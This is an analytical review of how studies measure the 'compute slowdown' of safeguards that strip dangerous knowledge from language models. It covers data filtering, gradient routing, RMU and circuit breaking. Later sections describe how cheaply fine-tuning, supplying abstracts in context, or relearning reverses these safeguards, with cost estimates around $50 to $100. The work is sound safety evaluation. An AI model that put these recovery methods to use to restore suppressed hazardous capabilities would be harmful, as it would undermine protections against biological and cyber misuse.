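The simpler curves in the safeguard studies are easier to fit. A power law with two constants is a straight line on a log-log plot, so ordinary least squares finds the best line without a search that could fail. Adding a floor makes the curve more realistic but requires a search, and with four baselines it would leave only one more data point than there are constants to fit. A researcher with so few points would do better to train more small baselines than to fit a more complicated curve.

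### What the error bars leave out

Rathi and Radford report their figure of 7,000 without a range. Shilov and colleagues also report their penalties as single numbers, although they average the losses over three runs. Roland and colleagues give 90% intervals for most of their results. They train each method three times with different random seeds, which change the starting parameters and the order of the data, and calculate each interval from the spread of the three compute ratios.

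Three runs are enough to confirm a large difference, such as GRAM's lead over filtering when half the labels were missing, but too few to distinguish GRAM's 0.77 from filtering's 0.78 in the experiment with children's stories.

The intervals leave out any error in the reference curve, which pools three baseline runs. Roland and colleagues explain that fitting three separate curves would add noise and widen the intervals. Pooling does make the curve more accurate, but some error remains. Because every method shares the curve, this error shifts all the ratios for a subject in the same direction, so it has little effect on which method looks best but could change the size of the estimated slowdown.

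The intervals also don't cover the choices in this section, such as leaving out the floor or using checkpoints. A different choice would shift the result by the same amount in every run, so repeating the training can't reveal the shift.

The points at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters matter most for judging whether removal keeps getting stronger with scale, but they come from single runs and so have no uncertainty intervals. Each of these sizes also has only one baseline run, so random variation in that run affects every ratio at that size.

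#### The odd result at 5 billion parameters

GRAM's ratio on virology, which these models were supposed to keep, jumps above the trend at 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues trace this to a change in how the program combined small batches of text into one update. In the smaller GRAM runs, all the batches in an update held the same kind of text. This made the models learn virology less well, so the researchers sampled sensitive text three or four times as often to compensate. At 5 billion parameters, each update mixed different kinds of text, which fixed the problem, but they kept the extra sampling. A dotted line in their plot marks what they think the correct value would have been.

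A check of the explanation used single runs at 200 million parameters, without the extra sampling. In these runs, mixing the batches raised GRAM's ratio on retained subjects from 0.75 to 1.11.

The same test included an ordinary model with no safeguard, trained with unmixed batches. Measured against the baseline with mixed batches, it had a compute ratio of 0.76 on retained subjects and 0.95 on general text. The difference in batching had therefore produced an apparent slowdown of 1.3 on retained subjects, nearly as large as the 1.4 that GRAM achieved on forgotten subjects. Although a small slowdown is easy to calculate precisely, it is also easy to produce by accident, so the safeguarded model and the baseline need to match in every detail of training except the safeguard.

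### What to report with a slowdown

The most useful thing to report alongside any slowdown would be the losses used to calculate it. With the safeguarded model's loss and the loss and compute of every baseline, other researchers can redo the conversion with whatever curve they prefer. They also need the figures to enough decimal places. The Chinchilla paper's main text rounds its exponent for training data from 0.2849 to 0.28. For the model with one billion parameters, this rounding alone raises the predicted loss by about 0.06 nats, equivalent to changing compute by a factor of about 1.6.

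A paper that reports a slowdown should also state:

- the formula for the curve, including whether it has a floor, and how much the slowdown changes with a plausible floor added or removed,
- whether the baseline points are finished models or checkpoints, along with their sizes, amounts of training text and learning-rate schedules,
- whether the matched baseline compute lies within the range of the baselines,
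- how many times the researchers trained the baselines and the safeguarded model,
- whether they corrected the models' outputs before measuring the loss, and
- the compute ratio on retained subjects, from the same kind of curve.

The range of uncertainty should come from repeatedly resampling the training runs of both the baselines and the safeguarded model, refitting the curve each time, and converting the loss again. Because the errors multiply, the range will usually be lopsided, like the 3,100 to 18,700 around 7,000.

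When a result lies beyond the smallest baseline, researchers should report the measured limit first and the extrapolated figure second. For token removal, they would report a slowdown of more than 890, then about 7,000 if the baseline's line continues. For SGTM on Wikipedia, they would report more than 56, then about 100 by extrapolation. Training the missing baselines would be better still. Two more models in Rathi and Radford's series, with 13 million and 22 million parameters, would together take about one five-thousandth of the largest model's compute, and the 7,000 figure would no longer depend on extrapolation.

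## Whether the figures compare across subjects and model sizes

Roland and colleagues report compute ratios because, they argue, the ratios are comparable across datasets and model sizes, while differences in loss are not. Converting to compute does remove one obstacle to comparing subjects, which is that loss falls at different rates in each, but several others remain. A slowdown of 20 in biology and 1.4 in cybersecurity therefore may not mean that the biology safeguard worked much better.

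### What the conversion corrects

Equal differences in loss can correspond to very different amounts of training. Shilov and colleagues point out that a model needs much less data and compute to go from a loss of 10 to 9, where it is still close to random guessing, than from 3 to 2. On a power law with an exponent of 0.05, the first improvement requires multiplying compute by about 8, and the second by about 3,300.

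The curves for different subjects also have different slopes. Held, Hall and colleagues (*Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, 2025) trained 255 models using 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP each and measured their loss on MMLU exam questions. They measured loss in bits per byte of text, which allows comparisons between models that split text into tokens differently. On one of the three training datasets, as compute increased over this range, loss fell from 2.45 to 1.56 on science and technology questions and from 3.16 to about 1.61 on humanities questions. Power laws through these points have exponents of about 0.098 for science and 0.146 for humanities.

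Suppose that a safeguard raised the loss of the largest model by 0.6 in both subjects. The slowdowns would be

science: (2.16 / 1.56)^(1/0.098) ≈ 28,

humanities: (2.21 / 1.61)^(1/0.146) ≈ 9.

The slowdown also depends on model size. If the safeguard raised the science loss by 0.6 in the smallest model, from 2.45 to 3.05, the slowdown would be about 9. The same gap in loss therefore corresponds to a different gap in compute in each of the three cases, so Roland and colleagues are right that raw gaps mislead. Converting loss to compute does, however, require a separate reference curve for each subject.

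The ratio also cancels some differences between developers. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) notes that model families may differ in how efficiently they use compute. If one developer's methods reach any given loss with half the compute, the matched baseline compute and the full baseline compute both halve, and the ratio stays the same. The difference in efficiency doesn't cancel if it grows with scale, as it does for some training improvements.

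### How much of the subject the baseline saw

A safeguard can remove only what the baseline would have learned, which depends on the training data. Biology made up 3.7% of the tokens in the Wikipedia experiment, or about 137 million. In Roland and colleagues' experiments, the four sensitive subjects together made up 1% of the general data, so biology's share in the Wikipedia experiment was about 15 times that of virology or cybersecurity in theirs. Medicine was probably more common still in Rathi and Radford's educational web pages. If the documents their classifier flagged were of average length, the medical tokens in those documents made up about 9% of the text.

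The slowdowns from document filtering follow the same order, with medicine highest, then biology, then the four small subjects, but the studies differ in too many other ways for this to prove much. Roland and colleagues came closer to a direct test with their children's stories. They increased the number of sensitive topics from 4 to 20 while holding the topics' combined share at 20% of the training text, so the average share of each topic fell from 5% to 1%. GRAM's compute ratio on forgotten topics rose modestly, staying between about 0.65 and 0.74. They expected a rise because each module had less data to learn from.

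That is a small change for a fivefold cut in each topic's share, which suggests that a topic's share alone can't explain the difference between slowdowns of 1.4 and 20. But the forgotten topics also changed as their number grew, and children's stories have so much in common that the share of any one topic may matter less than usual. A better test would be to train several baselines with different amounts of data on the same subject.

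Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that their forget domain probably takes up more of the training text than a dangerous subject would in practice. A slowdown for all of biology is therefore a poor guide to the slowdown for one narrow branch of virology.

Larger models were also trained on more forget-domain text, because Roland and colleagues kept each subject's share of the training data fixed. The 50-million-parameter baseline was trained on about 2.4 million tokens of virology, and the 5-billion-parameter baseline on about 250 million. Their scaling trend therefore combines the effects of a larger model and more text about each subject.

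In their fine-tuning attack, by contrast, Roland and colleagues always used about half a million tokens. That is more than a fifth of what the smallest baseline had seen on a subject, but only about 0.2% of what the largest had seen. They therefore expected the attack to recover less in larger models. The results show how models of different sizes respond to the same small attack, but not to one that grows with the model.

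### What general text teaches anyway

Removing every labeled story on a topic left a compute ratio of 0.78 on children's stories. On Wikipedia, the weak filter left a ratio of 0.05, even though it missed biology in articles about other subjects. Judged by the ratio alone, the weak filter looks far stronger than the one that removed every labeled story. Most of the difference probably comes from how much of each subject a model can learn from other text.

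Roland and colleagues suspect that the same kind of transfer explains the high ratios of their small models. An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose that general text alone brings a small model's loss on cybersecurity down to 4.00, and that cybersecurity text would lower it only to 3.95. In a large model, general text brings the loss to 2.80 and cybersecurity text would lower it to 2.50. With an exponent of 0.1, the slowdowns from perfect filtering are

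small model: (4.00 / 3.95)^10 ≈ 1.13,

large model: (2.80 / 2.50)^10 ≈ 3.1.

The compute ratios are 0.88 and 0.32, although the filter removed all the cybersecurity text in both cases.

Roland and colleagues present this as speculation, and their evidence bears on only part of it. They took one sentence each from virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics and compared the loss on every token with and without the subject. Removing the subject raised the loss mainly on specialist words, such as "latency" and "fission", and hardly changed it on ordinary ones. This fits the idea that models learn to predict the ordinary words from general text. But they chose the sentences to illustrate the effect, and they did not compare model sizes.

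A high compute ratio can therefore mean that a safeguard is weak, or that general text covers much of the subject. Comparing it with the ratio of a perfectly filtered model on the same subject helps to tell these apart, as it did for GRAM. The source of the remaining ability doesn't matter for judging danger, though. A model that can learn most of cybersecurity from ordinary programming text will still learn it when the filter is perfect.

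### Which text the loss is averaged over

Rathi and Radford tested their models on medical research articles and used their token-labeling method to remove unrelated tokens from the test text, so their loss is mostly an average over medical tokens. The other two studies averaged the loss over whole articles and papers, including ordinary words.

This choice can change the slowdown enormously. Suppose that a fifth of the tokens in a set of articles are medical. The baseline has a loss of 3.0 on these and 2.5 on the others, and filtering raises the loss on the medical tokens to 4.5 without affecting the rest. The average over all tokens then rises from 2.6 to 2.9. If the baseline's loss on both kinds of token follows a power law with an exponent of 0.05, the slowdowns are

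medical tokens only: (4.5 / 3.0)^20 ≈ 3,300,

all tokens: (2.9 / 2.6)^20 ≈ 9.

The model and the filter are the same in both calculations. These numbers are invented, but the difference in test text could explain a good part of the gap between the slowdown of 7,000 in medicine and the much smaller figures elsewhere. Averaging over medical tokens gives a more sensitive measure of lost medical knowledge, while averaging over whole articles better reflects how well the model handles medical writing. Either is reasonable, but a slowdown from one isn't comparable with a slowdown from the other.

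### How gaps between kinds of text change with compute

A relative scaling law, as Held and colleagues define it, describes how the ratio of two losses changes with compute:

G(C) = γ × C^Δ.

Here γ sets the initial gap, and Δ is the reference text's scaling exponent minus the other text's exponent. The gap narrows if Δ is negative, because the model improves faster on the other text, and widens if Δ is positive. The formula can also compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one on the same text, where a widening gap means a growing slowdown.

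The gaps between academic subjects mostly narrowed as compute increased. On a training dataset of openly licensed text, the models with the least compute did 29% worse on humanities questions than on science questions, while those with the most compute did at most 5% worse. Equal slowdowns can therefore correspond to quite different drops in how well a model predicts text in each subject. With the exponents from the earlier example, cutting compute tenfold raises the loss by about 25% in science and 40% in humanities.

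The trend was less uniform across varieties of written English. With each tenfold increase in compute, the gap between Canadian and US English narrowed by 0.3% to 0.5%, while the gap between Sri Lankan and US English widened by 0.5% to 0.9%. Across ten varieties, the change in the gap correlated strongly (0.82 to 0.84) with the number of English speakers online in each country, but the starting gap showed no clear relation to that number.

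If the number of speakers online is a fair guide to the amount of training text, this suggests that more text on a subject mainly makes a model improve faster with scale. Filtering removes almost all forget-domain text, so it should flatten the curve, as Rathi and Radford found for medicine. Different rates of improvement also mean that a ranking of subjects at one model size may not hold at another. Two of the English varieties, from Singapore and Nigeria, swapped ranks as compute grew.

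Held and colleagues also varied model size and the amount of training text separately. Larger models trained on the same amount of text showed the shifts between varieties, but training a model of fixed size on more text improved results on all the varieties together and left the gaps almost unchanged. Roland and colleagues' checkpoints differ only in how much text the model was trained on, while the baselines in the other two studies also differ in size. A safeguard could therefore appear to have removed one subject more thoroughly than another on one kind of reference curve but not on the other.

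### Equal losses after different training data

Matching a filtered model to a baseline with the same loss is most useful if the two models also perform alike on other tests of the subject. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied when this happens. They collected more than 6,000 checkpoints and plotted each model's loss on one kind of text against its loss on another. The points followed a curve of the form

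L_y = K × (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y,

where L_x and L_y are the two losses, E_x and E_y are their floors, and K and κ are constants. They then changed one part of the training at a time to see whether the curve moved.

Changing the training data substantially changed the relationship between training loss and performance on other tasks. The tokenizer and the architecture generally had small effects, even between transformers and Mamba, a very different design. Model size, context length and optimizer settings had little or no effect. The study concluded that two models with similar training losses will perform similarly on other tasks if they learned from the same data.

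Baseline models of different sizes trained on the same unfiltered text should lie on one curve relating loss on medical articles to loss on medical exam questions, so the first is a good predictor of the second. A filtered model has different training data and may lie on another curve. It could match a small baseline on the articles and still do better or worse than that baseline on the exam questions.

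The size of this effect is uncertain. Mayilvahanan and colleagues mostly compared entirely different datasets, whereas a filter may remove only a few percent of the text. But even removing duplicates from a dataset shifted the curve slightly, and a filter makes its largest change in the subject that researchers want to measure. On some datasets the curve also fitted worst at high losses, where strongly safeguarded models lie. Researchers could check whether filtering shifts the curve by plotting filtered and unfiltered models' losses on medical exam answers against their losses on medical articles. If all the models fell on one curve, a matched loss would be much more convincing. Researchers would need to repeat the check for each subject, because the size of the shift could differ between subjects.

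Two models with the same loss can also make different predictions. Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, point out that loss depends on the probability of the correct token but ignores how that token ranks against the alternatives. Suppose two models both give the correct token a probability of 30%. It is the first model's top choice, but the second model gives 40% to a wrong token. Both have the same loss on the correct token, but only the first would produce it when always choosing the most likely option. They therefore propose also measuring how often the correct token is among a model's top predictions.

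### Whether equal slowdowns mean equal losses of dangerous ability

Suppose a developer achieves a tenfold slowdown in both virology and cybersecurity. The model may have lost different amounts of dangerous ability in the two subjects, because that ability may grow suddenly with compute in one and gradually in the other.

To see how large the difference could be, let the share of dangerous tasks that an ordinary model can complete follow an S-shaped curve,

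success = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × d)),

where d is the number of tenfold increases in compute beyond the point of 50% success, and k is the steepness. Both subjects start at the same level of success:

| Growth of ability | k | Success with full compute | Success with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 4 | 88% | 12% |
| Gradual | 1 | 88% | 73% |

In this invented example, the same slowdown removes most of the ability in one subject but less than half in the other. Either subject could be the one where ability falls more steeply.

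One reply is that sudden jumps often come from how researchers score a test. Held and colleagues support this with results on MMLU, which other researchers had described as improving unpredictably. When they asked for only the letter of the answer, scale explained only 28% of the variation in loss. When they instead measured the probability of the letter and the answer's text together, scale explained 61%, and the best accuracy hardly changed. They could then predict accuracy from loss with an S-shaped curve, which also worked for models from other developers.

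This makes ability easier to forecast, but equal slowdowns can still give unequal protection. Both curves in the example are smooth, yet they give very different results. Many dangerous tasks are also all-or-nothing, because one wrong step may make the whole procedure fail. For such tasks, a sharp rise in success would be real under any scoring method. Held and colleagues accept that small gaps in loss can mean large differences in usefulness for large models.

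A stronger reply is that the developer can use the slowdown to choose which ordinary model to test. For a tenfold slowdown, the developer can train a baseline with a tenth of the compute and test it on virology and cybersecurity tasks to see what the slowdown means in each subject. The figures then don't have to mean the same thing in both. However, this works only if the safeguarded model performs like its matched baseline on those tasks, and the findings of Mayilvahanan and colleagues give reason to doubt that it does when the training data differ. The compute ratio is therefore much better suited to comparing two safeguards on one subject, with the same baseline and test text, than to comparing one safeguard's effect on two subjects.

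### Averages over several subjects

Averaging compute ratios over the forgotten subjects, as Roland and colleagues do, can hide that one subject was only weakly removed, although averaging slowdowns would hide it even more. Four subjects with ratios of 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.85 have the same average as four subjects at 0.25. In the first case, the safeguard has hardly affected the last subject, and someone who wants to misuse the model needs only that one.

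The published ratios vary between topics. One filtered model trained on children's stories had a ratio of 0.65 for stories about a deadline. The overall average for filtering was 0.78, so some of the other forgotten topics must have been above that. In the scaling experiment, the average combines cybersecurity and nuclear physics with Lisp, which isn't dangerous. The general training data contained a lot of code in other languages, and if this taught the models some Lisp, the average would understate how much they had lost in the other two subjects. The average can also fall without every subject's ratio falling.

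For a safeguard, reporting the ratio for every subject and using the highest as the headline figure would be more informative. The same problem exists within a subject, because the virology figure is itself an average over many kinds of virus. In the protein models, a single virus family accounted for most of the effect of filtering, so the average for viral proteins is a poor guide to how much the models lost on the other families.

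## What a matched loss leaves out

Rathi and Radford's largest token-removal model predicts medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Because the two models differ so much in everything else, it is doubtful that having the same loss on medical text means they can do the same things with medicine. The filtered model may therefore not be as harmless in medicine as the ordinary one.

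### Two models with the same medical loss

A small model that is poor at everything can have the same loss on medical articles as a large model that is good at everything except medicine, which a filter kept out of its training data. In that case, both answer medical questions badly.

The user then gives both models a medical textbook. The small model reads poorly, so it gets little from the book. The large model can find the right chapter, connect it with another one and apply both to the question. With a web browser, it could have found the textbook itself. The matched losses didn't reflect this difference, because researchers measure loss on articles without giving the models a textbook.

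A model's loss on an article depends a little on how well it uses what it has just read, since it predicts the later words from the earlier ones. But the 800-million-parameter models that Roland and colleagues trained take in at most 1,024 tokens at a time, or about two pages, which is too little to teach a subject.

A matched loss can also overstate the large model's medical knowledge. Suppose half the tokens in a set of articles are medical terms. The small model has a loss of 3.5 on the ordinary words and 4.5 on the medical terms, for an average of 4.0. If the large model has the same average but a loss of only 2.5 on the ordinary words, its loss on the medical terms must be 5.5, which is worse than the small model's. Scoring medical tokens almost exclusively, as Rathi and Radford do, mostly avoids this problem.

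A large filtered model can also recognize the removed subject without knowing much about it. Rathi and Radford trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity to distinguish medical tokens from others. It worked almost as well on the filtered models as on the unfiltered ones, and the gap shrank as the models grew. The filtered models did worse at separating text on neurology from text on infectious disease, which takes some knowledge of medicine.

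### Filtered models with the answer in front of them

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested what filtered models can do with information they never learned. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each and tried to filter out biology that could help someone make a biological weapon.

Their full filter has two stages. The first passes any document containing at least two blocklisted terms to the second, a small classifier that determines whether to drop it. Running both stages took less than 1% of the compute used in training. For their strong filter, they skipped the classifier and dropped every document the blocklist caught, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training data and 9.4% in a shorter final stage of training. The weak filter differed only in that final stage of training, where the classifier cleared some of the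 documents the blocklist caught and about 5% were dropped. All the models trained on the same number of tokens.

The unfiltered model scored about 50% on the biology questions in WMDP, only slightly better than the 46% from always choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two stricter tests. The first excluded every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. The second had 1,076 questions, and the model judged each answer without seeing the others.

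On the first test, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models treated with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's internal activity on harmful text. On the second test, the filtered models scored at chance. Both safeguards had at most a minor effect on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

Filtering did much better than circuit breaking when the researchers trained the models further. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of related scientific text, over ten times as much as the earlier safeguards did. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, not chosen for biology, quickly undid circuit breaking but did not affect the filtered models' scores.

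Filtering failed when the question came with the information needed to answer it. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and asked each question with and without its abstract. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking made it harder for models to use the abstract, which filtering did not, and the two together gave the best protection overall. But no model withstood fine-tuning combined with the abstract.

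Shilov and colleagues expect models trained with SGTM, their form of gradient routing, to have the same weakness, because SGTM also leaves the knowledge out of the model.

#### How much the open-book result matters

Each abstract contained the answer, so the test required only reading comprehension. A person with the abstract could read the answer there without a model, and O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about search tools, which people can also use on their own. The greater danger is a model that can combine many sources to solve a problem that none of them solves. The test doesn't measure that ability, and a model with 6.9 billion parameters would probably be bad at it. Larger models should be better. The slowdown from filtering rises as models grow, but larger filtered models are also more able to make up for what they don't know.

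In a discussion of their blog summary, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues respond to the objection that filtering becomes pointless once models can relearn a subject from text they are given. They reply that a company running the model on its own servers can monitor that text and step in before the model gives dangerous instructions, and that the model would have to read perhaps millions of tokens on virology, which takes compute. Monitoring doesn't protect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run unobserved. Reading takes compute in both cases, but little compared with training.

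A hosted model's ability to use supplied information can be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep dangerous knowledge in a database and connect the model to it only for trusted users.

Researchers could measure this ability in compute as well. They would put the same textbook chapter in front of every test article, measure the loss of the baselines and the filtered model again, and find the new matched baseline compute. Suppose that the chapter lowers the small matched model's loss from 4.0 to 3.8 and the large filtered model's from 4.0 to 3.4. If the baseline's open-book losses follow a power law with an exponent of 0.05, the compute an ordinary model would need to keep up with the filtered one rises by a factor of

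(3.8 / 3.4)^20 ≈ 9.

A closed-book slowdown of 7,000 would become an open-book slowdown of about 760, though these numbers are invented. The measurement would take little compute because it requires no new training.

### How suppressed knowledge produces a high loss

The thought experiment assumed that the large model had no medical knowledge, but a high loss doesn't establish that. The unlearning method RMU alters a model's internal activations on medical text so that the later layers can't use them, and the model predicts that text extremely badly. The parameters that store medical knowledge may have changed very little. Fine-tuning then only has to correct the altered activations, which takes much less text than learning medicine.

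Rathi and Radford's largest RMU model had a very high medical loss, but it needed the least medical text to get back to the unfiltered baseline's loss. The token-removal model needed 13 times as many tokens, the loss-masking model 3 times as many and the document-filtered model 1.5 times as many.

Shilov and colleagues found the same with their Wikipedia models. The RMU model recovered the baseline's loss on biology after 13 million tokens of biology text. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and the strictly filtered model and the SGTM model each needed 92 million.

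Roland and colleagues got a similar result when they fine-tuned every model on the same small sample. At 800 million parameters, about half a million tokens from each forgotten subject reversed most of the effect of MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a model's predictions on the forget domain as uncertain as possible, while filtering, LoRA and GRAM held up well. They show these results only as bars in a chart. For the models trained on children's stories, where the sample was about 33,000 tokens per topic, they print the average compute ratios:

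| Method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Share of the lost ratio regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 | 41% |
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 | 38% |
| LoRA | 0.69 | 0.77 | 27% |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 | 89% |

The last column divides the rise in the ratio by its original distance from 1. MaxEnt's figure is imprecise because its ratios varied a lot between runs, but MaxEnt clearly regained more than the others. The filtered model never saw the forgotten topics, so its rise from 0.78 to 0.87 shows how much any model would learn from the sample. GRAM's rise was almost the same.

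### What recovery costs

The SGTM model shows how different a slowdown and a recovery cost can be. Its compute penalty on biology was 99%, which sounds as though restoring the subject would mean repeating most of the training. The researchers fine-tuned it on an even mixture of biology and other articles, so 92 million tokens of biology meant 184 million tokens in total. The original training run used 3.7 billion tokens, and

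184 million / 3.7 billion ≈ 5%.

The model was the same size throughout, so the share of the original compute was also about 5%. Fine-tuning with that much compute had undone a 99% penalty.

The penalty compares the SGTM model with an ordinary one that has had little training in anything. The SGTM model had already learned grammar, general knowledge and chemistry, and had only biology left to learn. The baseline had seen about 137 million tokens of biology, so the SGTM model needed two-thirds as much biology text as the baseline had used to learn the subject.

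If a safeguard works by leaving a subject out, someone with the missing text can train the model on it, using about the same share of the original compute as the subject's share of the training data. This suggests a rough ceiling on the compute needed to recover the subject. The share was 3.7% for biology on Wikipedia and 0.25% for each of Roland and colleagues' subjects. The ceiling is the same whether the slowdown is 20-fold or 20,000-fold. It would be higher if models learn a subject less well when it comes at the end of training, and Shilov and colleagues cite some evidence that they do.

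The Wikipedia results are consistent with this. SGTM's slowdown was about five times the weak filter's, but recovery took only 8% more training. In medicine, the slowdown from token removal was over 200 times that from document filtering, and recovery took about nine times as much training.

#### Prices in dollars

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports that bringing the largest model's loss on viral proteins back to the unfiltered model's level took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs, or $47 to $79 of computing time. That model has 3 billion parameters. By the usual approximation, the recovery took less than half a percent of the compute for the original training run, although the strictest filter had removed 4.8% of the training entries. Smaller models cost less to restore.

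The paper also estimates that one full run of the fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50, and it concludes that reversing the filter would take less than $100. The run lasted 10,000 steps and used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of what the model had originally trained on. O'Brien and colleagues present it as an attack that their models resisted. Even on their reading, the strongest published evidence that filtering is durable comes from an attack that cost about $50.

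These prices leave out the work of finding and preparing suitable text, and they assume that the attacker knows how to fine-tune a model. Most of the relevant data for protein models is public. Where data is hard to get, access to it may be a bigger obstacle than compute, and neither the slowdown nor the recovery cost includes that obstacle.

#### Raising the cost beyond filtering

O'Brien and colleagues tried to make their models harder to retrain by training them on documents with false information about dangerous biology. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and in many cases fine-tuning on these documents raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous-knowledge tests. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models focus more on biology, which helped them guess.

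A more direct approach worked better. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models on educational web pages with the most medical fifth of the text removed. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model slightly worse at predicting them. They then counted the tokens of medical research articles that each model needed to match the loss of an unfiltered model. At about 1 billion parameters, the results were:

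| Method | Rise in loss on answers to medical questions | Medical tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

RMU raised the loss on medical answers the most, yet the model with suppression during training took nearly 14 times as many tokens to recover as the RMU model. The RMU model was built from the document-filtered model, and early in fine-tuning its loss dropped steeply towards that model's curve. One would expect this if fine-tuning first removed the misdirection, leaving the filtered model.

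With document filtering, the number of tokens needed to restore the loss fell slightly as models grew, from 0.13 million at 113 million parameters to 0.10 million at 1 billion, while the training data grew ninefold. Rathi and Radford's slowdown for document filtering rises with model size over a similar range, so a developer who looked only at the slowdown would conclude that larger models are better protected. With suppression during training, the number of tokens needed to restore the loss rose more than fivefold over the same range.

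#### Recovered loss and recovered knowledge

A novel runs to about 100,000 tokens, which is too little text to teach anyone medicine. The document-filtered model probably matched the unfiltered one largely by learning how research articles are written. Both models had trained on educational web pages, but only the filtered model then trained on research articles. Rathi and Radford's measurements of the training needed for recovery have the same problem, because they also trained their models on web pages and fine-tuned them on research articles. Roland and colleagues reduced this problem by including research papers on other topics in the general training data.

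A loss-based estimate of the fine-tuning needed for recovery can therefore be too low, just as a slowdown can be too high. Fine-tuning the unfiltered baseline on the same articles before comparing would fix this. Testing the models on questions also helps. Glarou and Jaggi kept attacking the two largest models well after their loss on articles had recovered. At the end, the models trained with suppression still did worse on medical questions than those trained with document filtering alone, and about as well as those trained with token filtering.

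### Whether loss predicts performance on tasks

If loss reliably predicted what a model can do, models with matched losses would at least answer questions from memory equally well. The best evidence for this comes from models trained on the same data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that such models perform alike when their losses match, and Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) rely partly on that finding for their advice on experimental design in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They restrict their method to research that leaves the data unchanged, and expect research on data to need different techniques. Filtering changes the data, so it falls outside the conditions where the rule has support.

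Matching models by loss requires only that the safeguarded model and the baseline lie on the same curve from loss to test scores, whatever the curve's shape. The best-known evidence against loss as a predictor is *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), which reviewed existing data on how task performance changes with loss and found a close fit to a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases. Small changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. These findings make it hard to forecast a large model's test scores from small models, but they are a smaller problem for matching.

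Specialized models give mixed results too. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) studies models with up to about 200 million parameters, trained on chemical data. It reports that training loss fell steadily with more parameters and more data, but in some settings the loss did not predict how well the models did on downstream tasks.

The protein models are more informative because they allow a direct comparison of filtered and unfiltered models on both loss and a practical task. Filtering raised the loss on viral proteins at every model size, but it significantly reduced the ability to predict the effects of mutations in these proteins only in the two largest models, with 650 million and 3 billion parameters.

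Loss and task performance also recovered at different rates. At 3 billion parameters, mutation prediction returned to the unfiltered model's level after 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs of fine-tuning, while the loss took 14 to 24. Using the loss to estimate the compute needed to restore mutation prediction would have given a figure two to five times too high.

In medicine, document filtering did less damage than token filtering both when Rathi and Radford measured loss on articles and when they judged written answers. Glarou and Jaggi found the same order when they measured loss on answers to medical questions. Loss therefore seems good enough to rank filters by how much a model has forgotten, but the evidence does not show that models with the same loss have the same level of skill.

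### Safeguards that have no meaningful slowdown

The compute measure misses safeguards that aren't meant to make the model worse at predicting text. The simplest example is an output classifier, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The compute ratio is therefore 1, the same as for a model with no safeguard, even if the classifier blocks nearly every harmful answer.

Refusal training changes the parameters, which makes its compute ratio harder to interpret. The loss on medical articles may rise a little because the training shifts the model toward conversations, but that rise is unrelated to how often the model refuses. A researcher could instead measure the loss on harmful answers to harmful questions, but the result would depend on the length of the answers.

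Suppose that an ordinary model has a loss of 2 on every token of a harmful answer. After refusal training, the model finds the first five tokens very unlikely, with a loss of 12 each, because it would normally begin with a refusal. Once those five tokens are in place, it predicts the rest as well as before. On an answer of 200 tokens, the average loss is

(5 × 12 + 195 × 2) / 200 = 2.25,

and with an exponent of 0.05 the slowdown is (2.25 / 2)^20, or about 11. On an answer of 20 tokens, the average loss is 4.5 and the slowdown is about 11 million. The model and its refusals are the same in both cases, so neither number says anything useful about the safeguard. The share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the effort it takes to get around the refusals, would be much better measures.

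Circuit breaking falls between the two groups. It changes how the model processes harmful text, so it may well raise the loss, but a high loss would have the same weakness as RMU's. A closed-book loss would also not measure circuit breaking's main advantage over filtering, which is that it stops models from using harmful information provided in their context.

The measure also leaves out how one safeguard affects another. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The token-removal model refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered baseline, without refusing other requests notably more often. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. A developer who plans to add refusal training would therefore have a reason to prefer token removal even if the two filters had the same slowdown.

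## Whether effective compute can set a risk threshold

A developer who knows a safeguard's slowdown might use it to decide how large a model can safely become. Suppose that ordinary models become dangerous in virology once their training compute reaches some amount C*. With a slowdown of k, a safeguarded model trained with compute C is about as good at virology as an ordinary model trained with C / k. It therefore stays below the danger level as long as

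C < k × C*.

Better training methods have the same effect as more hardware, so the compute in this argument is effective compute, which counts both. If the largest models' effective compute grows g-fold each year, the safeguard delays the danger by

delay in years = log k / log g.

With a slowdown of 100 and tenfold growth, the delay is two years. The table applies the formula to slowdowns from the published experiments.

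| Slowdown | Delay at tenfold growth a year | Delay at thirtyfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.8 months | 1.2 months |
| 20 | 1.3 years | 0.9 years |
| 30 | 1.5 years | 1.0 year |
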